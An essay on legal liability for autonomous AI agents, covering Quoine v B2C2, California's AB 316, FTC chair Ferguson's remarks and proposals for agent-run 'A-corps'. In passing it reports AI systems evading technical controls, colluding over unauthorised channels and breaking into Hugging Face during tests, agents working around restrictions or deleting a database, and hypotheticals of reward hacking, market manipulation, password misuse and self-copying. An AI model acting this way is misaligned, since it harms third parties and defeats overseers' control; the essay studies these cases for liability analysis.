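A case from Singapore was harder because the rule in question depended on knowledge. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, where B2C2 traded using software that one of B2C2's directors, Maxime Boonen, had designed almost alone. The software based its prices on other traders' orders, and Boonen had programmed it to sell one Ether for 10 Bitcoin when there were too few orders. In April 2017, the market rate was about 0.04 Bitcoin per Ether.

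The fallback led to an extraordinary set of trades:

1. On 13 April, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed most of the standing orders on its exchange. The program lost access to outside prices, and the supply of orders gradually thinned out.
2. On 19 April, the exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed Ether might be unable to repay it. It automatically bought Ether for them at the best available price.
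3. The best available price was B2C2's fallback. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 Ether for about 3,092 Bitcoin. At the market rate, it would have received about 12.

Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Quoine replied that the customers had been mistaken about the price. Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one party is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knows it. A court can also set a contract aside if the other party should have known of the mistake and acted unconscionably. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades while the two companies' programs were making them.

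In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the majority of the Singapore Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer, Boonen, knew. They asked whether, when he chose the program's fallback price, he knew or should have known that only a mistaken trader would accept it, and whether he was trying to take advantage of such a mistake. They also considered anything he or B2C2 had learned between the programming and the trades, since someone who discovers a mistake and lets the program keep running may be exploiting it.

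The majority accepted the trial judge's finding that Boonen had mainly wanted to keep the software running and protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He had thought a trade at that price unlikely and had not considered customers whose positions the exchange might forcibly close. The contracts therefore stood, and Quoine had broken its agreement by cancelling the trades. The majority also thought the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contracts.

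Two legal scholars, Low and Mik, had objected that a programmer can't know about a future mistake. The majority answered that the programmer need only have foreseen the type of mistake, not its details. Jonathan Mance, who dissented, would have asked what B2C2 would have thought if it had known the circumstances when the trades took place. The majority had rejected a similar test, which imagined the traders meeting just before the deal, as "wholly artificial" because both sides had chosen to trade without a last look at the terms.

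### From a typed price to a learned habit

The majority confined this reasoning to deterministic programs, which always produce the same output from the same input. It said that such programs do only what their programmers told them to do. But a learned system, such as a neural network with its random choices switched off, may also give the same output every time even though nobody chose that output. Boonen's state of mind was useful evidence because he had picked the number 10 and could explain why.

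If B2C2 had instead trained an agent by rewarding it for profit, the agent might have learned to post absurd prices whenever another trader's software seemed to be failing, and no programmer could have explained why it chose a price of 10. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites research in which trading agents similarly learned to pump up a stock's price and then sell, although nobody had asked them to.

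Under the ruling, the knowledge of whoever runs such an agent would still count until the contract is made, and knowing the type of mistake would still be enough. If B2C2's tests had shown the agent posting absurd prices in 40 of 1,000 simulated failures, and B2C2 had used it anyway, a court could find that the company knew its agent exploited other traders' errors. "Exploited" is an intentional description of the agent, but it would help to establish what B2C2 knew.

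Under a rule that requires actual knowledge, a company would be in a stronger position if it ran no tests. A rule that also covers what the company should have known reduces this incentive not to test, but applying it requires a standard for how much testing is reasonable.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warns that autonomous AI may make the requirement that harm be foreseeable harder to apply, but one of its own examples suggests a partial answer. A program trained to play a boat-racing game scored more points by circling a harbour, hitting other boats and catching fire, than it could by finishing the race. The designers may not have foreseen this behaviour, but anyone who now trains software with rewards has good reason to expect that it may score points in ways nobody wanted, and can test for this before letting it handle money.

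### California's ban on one defence

California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The governor signed the bill on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to EPIC.

The law defines AI partly by its "explicit or implicit objectives" and its ability to "infer" how to produce outputs, but the law's requirements apply to the people and organisations behind the AI.

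Despite the ban, defendants may still raise any other defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and may present evidence that another person or entity was partly at fault. If the design company with the folder agent were in California and its partner sued for negligence, the company could not use the defence that the agent had deleted the price list on its own. It could still argue that the partner would have missed the deadline anyway, that nobody could have foreseen the deletion, or that the developer was partly to blame for a rule based on file names. The foreseeability argument would be weak, because the IT manager had turned off the prompt that might have prevented the loss.

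TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that the bill risked imposing strict liability for any harm associated with AI. The committee replied that the bill did not change the basis for liability, so a victim suing for negligence still has to prove it.

The legislators did change their position on foreseeability, however. In a spring 2025 analysis, the Assembly's judiciary committee predicted that defendants might say their AI had acted unforeseeably, "a contention this bill seeks to foreclose". TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that courts might then exclude relevant evidence, and the final text explicitly allows evidence about foreseeability.

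A company can therefore still argue that nobody could have foreseen what its agent did, even though it can't argue that the agent acted autonomously. For a system that learned its behaviour, the two arguments may rest on much the same facts. The responsibility gap that Matthias described can still leave a victim in California without compensation, unless the court finds that the company should have foreseen that type of harm or applies strict liability.

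The immediate effect may be modest, since the Office of Senate Floor Analyses found no example of a defendant who had used the forbidden defence successfully. Supporters wanted to rule it out before companies could spend years testing it in court.

The law also doesn't settle how developers, deployers and users should divide the loss. All three may be defendants, and each can blame the others or the victim, so blame leakage remains possible. Although the law prevents defendants from naming the machine as the culprit, it doesn't guarantee that anyone who can pay will be liable.

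### The hammer and the audit trail

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, wants to avoid anthropomorphic language altogether. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, an interviewer asked him about an OpenAI agent that had hacked an Australian government health portal. Ferguson said he would continue to resist "this anthropomorphizing of these tools", including the idea that agents "break loose" and have "wills and desires of their own" (Bolt, 2026, *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI*).

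Ferguson said that in many cases where companies had announced that agents escaped their control, the audit trails showed instead that the agents "were instructed to go do things and they did it". He compared an agent to a hammer and said that the man who wielded it should suffer the consequences. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that Ferguson also described anthropomorphic language as an attempt to shield companies from liability.

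On 30 September, a senior FTC official said the agency planned to demand information and compel testimony from executives at several AI organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a research group that both companies had used to investigate incidents. The Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* describes the investigation as the first official US enforcement action to examine rogue AI agents. The investigation makes the FTC a forum in Bovens's sense, because the agency can question the companies and sue them, though an investigation doesn't establish that a company broke the law.

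Ferguson's claim about the audit trails is only partly consistent with what companies have disclosed. Chesterman (2026), in *They can book trips and manage work projects*, recounts an incident that OpenAI reported in July. During tests of their cybersecurity abilities, OpenAI's systems evaded technical controls, worked together through unauthorised channels and broke into computers they were not supposed to reach, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Since this was a test of hacking, someone had presumably told the systems to attack something, but not necessarily Hugging Face.

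Other cases fit Ferguson's description even less well. *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) reports that models from Anthropic as well as OpenAI had breached outside organisations during testing. Nobody had asked PocketOS's agent to delete a database, and in most of the cases in Anthropic's October report, Claude had worked around a restriction. An audit trail can show that someone assigned a task without showing that anyone ordered the harm. Ferguson limited his claim to "a lot of these circumstances", but the remarks Bolt quotes do not identify a particular audit trail.

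Zweifel-Keegan's conclusion that people should answer for the harm doesn't depend on this claim. He describes the agents that attacked Hugging Face as "improperly sandboxed", meaning that OpenAI had not isolated them well enough from other systems. A company that runs hacking tests without adequate isolation may be careless even if it told the agents to stay inside the test.

The hammer comparison also tends to protect developers, because a hammer's maker is rarely liable for what its user does. Ferguson made a similar argument in 2024, when he dissented from an FTC settlement with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake consumer reviews. He objected to penalising the developer of a multipurpose tool for potential misuse by others. The comparison places responsibility on OpenAI for its own tests, where it was both developer and user, but in the PocketOS case it would place responsibility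 on Crane, who was using the agent and lost the data.

Treating an agent as a mere tool can also make it harder to prove what a developer knew. Suppose a company advertises an agent that "always stays within its permissions", and the FTC wants to show that the claim misled customers. The best evidence might be an internal report that the agent, when blocked, used someone else's password in 30 of 1,000 test runs. This is evidence of a disposition, a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. If the FTC had insisted that agents only do what people tell them, the company could reply that it had told this agent to respect its permissions.

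Courts have long dealt with a similar question about dogs. Under a traditional common-law rule, someone bitten by a dog could recover damages by showing that the owner knew it was inclined to bite. Describing the dog's temperament helped to make the owner liable and didn't require blaming the dog. Ferguson denied that agents have wills and desires of their own, which is compatible with their having dispositions, as long as lawyers don't confuse the two.

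His factual claim matters more under laws that require intent. In a Senate hearing that same week, the law professor Paul Ohm testified that US hacking laws are poorly suited to autonomous agents. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, for example, requires that a person "intentionally access" a computer. If an audit trail showed that an employee had told an agent to break into Hugging Face, prosecutors could argue that the employee had the required intent. If the agent had picked the target, perhaps no person had that intent, and prosecutors could not charge the agent.

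The FTC has more room to act because it can sue over unfair or deceptive practices, and it has acted against companies that failed to take reasonable measures to protect consumers' data. Zweifel-Keegan expects companies to need logs that record who authorised a task, what permissions the agent had and which limits the company enforced. Such logs could also show, in each case, whether Ferguson was right that the agent did as it was told.

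### Making the agent itself pay

Another approach is to give agents their own legal status. In a resolution of 16 February 2017, the European Parliament suggested that the most advanced robots might one day become "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused. More than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law and ethics opposed the idea in an open letter the following year. They argued that Parliament had overestimated what robots could do, and that a company's legal personality depends on there being people who direct the company.

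Critics also worried that electronic persons would protect the people behind them. In 2023 the legal scholar Michael Duffy, quoted by the Office of Senate Floor Analyses, warned that legal personhood for AI might let those who had profited from creating it avoid liability. By 2020 the European Parliament had itself concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality. If an electronic person had to register, it would be easy to identify, but it could pay only with money that someone had given it or let it keep.

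Arbel and colleagues try to keep attention on the people behind AI agents. They imagine that in 2030 someone lets an AI assistant speed up their home internet. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself and consults models from other companies. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been connecting through a defence contractor's network. Some of the AI agents involved no longer exist, and no company acknowledges the agent that approved the connection. A court would have to find out what each agent did and whose it was before it could consider whether anyone was careless.

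Their solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company that people own and AI agents run. It would work as follows:

1. The owners register the A-corp and disclose who they are.
2. They give a digital key to a managing agent, which can give other agents limited permissions, for example to spend up to $100.
3. Each official action carries a certificate that identifies the A-corp. Anything an agent does with that certificate counts as the A-corp's own act, so the A-corp can't argue that the agent exceeded its authority.
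4. A victim sues the A-corp, and the court can take its assets.

Arbel and colleagues think that holding only owners liable is not enough, because owners can't monitor everything their agents do. They compare this to a legal system in which, if a Wal-Mart employee committed murder, only Wal-Mart could be liable. Because an agent needs money and computing power to pursue its goals, they expect the threat of losing both to make it more careful.

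This may sound like anthropomorphism, but when they write that an agent "wants" something, they mean it in a "purely behaviorist sense" and do not claim that agents feel fear or satisfaction. Their argument only requires that agents act in ways that tend to bring about certain results, and change course when a penalty would get in the way. This is close to Dennett's intentional stance. If they are right, agents that can lose their assets should cause less harm than agents that can't, which researchers could test.

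The prediction may fail for some agents even if feelings are irrelevant. A penalty that arrives two years later will not deter an agent whose goals change with small changes in its instructions, or one that is about to finish its only task. Arbel and colleagues expect badly organised A-corps to run out of money and disappear, leaving those whose agents pursue a coherent set of goals. But people may suffer losses in the meantime, and they might not be compensated. The comparison with an employee is also imperfect, because the money an A-corp loses ultimately belongs to its human owners.

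The register would make the owners easier to identify, but wouldn't ensure that victims can collect. By default, an A-corp's owners would risk only what they invested in it. Courts could take their other assets if they gave the A-corp too little money, mixed its funds with their own or used it to hide fraud. Owners would also be directly liable if they ordered the wrongdoing or negligently created a harmful AI. Arbel and colleagues would consider unlimited liability if these rules prove too weak.

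The choice of rule can make a large difference to a victim. Suppose a delivery company has $2 million, its agent controls a separate fund of $50,000, and the agent causes a stranger to lose $400,000:

| Legal arrangement | Who is liable | What the victim can collect |
|---|---|---|
| **Negligence, with California's ban** | The company or the developer, if it was careless | $400,000 if a careless party can pay, otherwise nothing |
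| **Strict liability for the company** | The company | $400,000 |
| **Electronic person liable only up to its own fund** | The agent | $50,000 |
| **A-corp owned by the company** | The A-corp, if it committed a legal wrong | $50,000, and more only if a court can reach the company's other assets |

An A-corp would therefore help this victim if no person or ordinary company had been careless, but strict liability would help far more. The A-corp's main advantage is that it connects an agent's actions to a known owner, and a legislature could require that connection without limiting what the owner has to pay.

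Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability partly because it would encourage people to use A-corps voluntarily. But they expect that voluntary use will not be enough, since a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle has no chance to insist that it be registered. They think governments should eventually require registration for agents that deal with the public, which would reduce the need to offer owners limited liability as an incentive.
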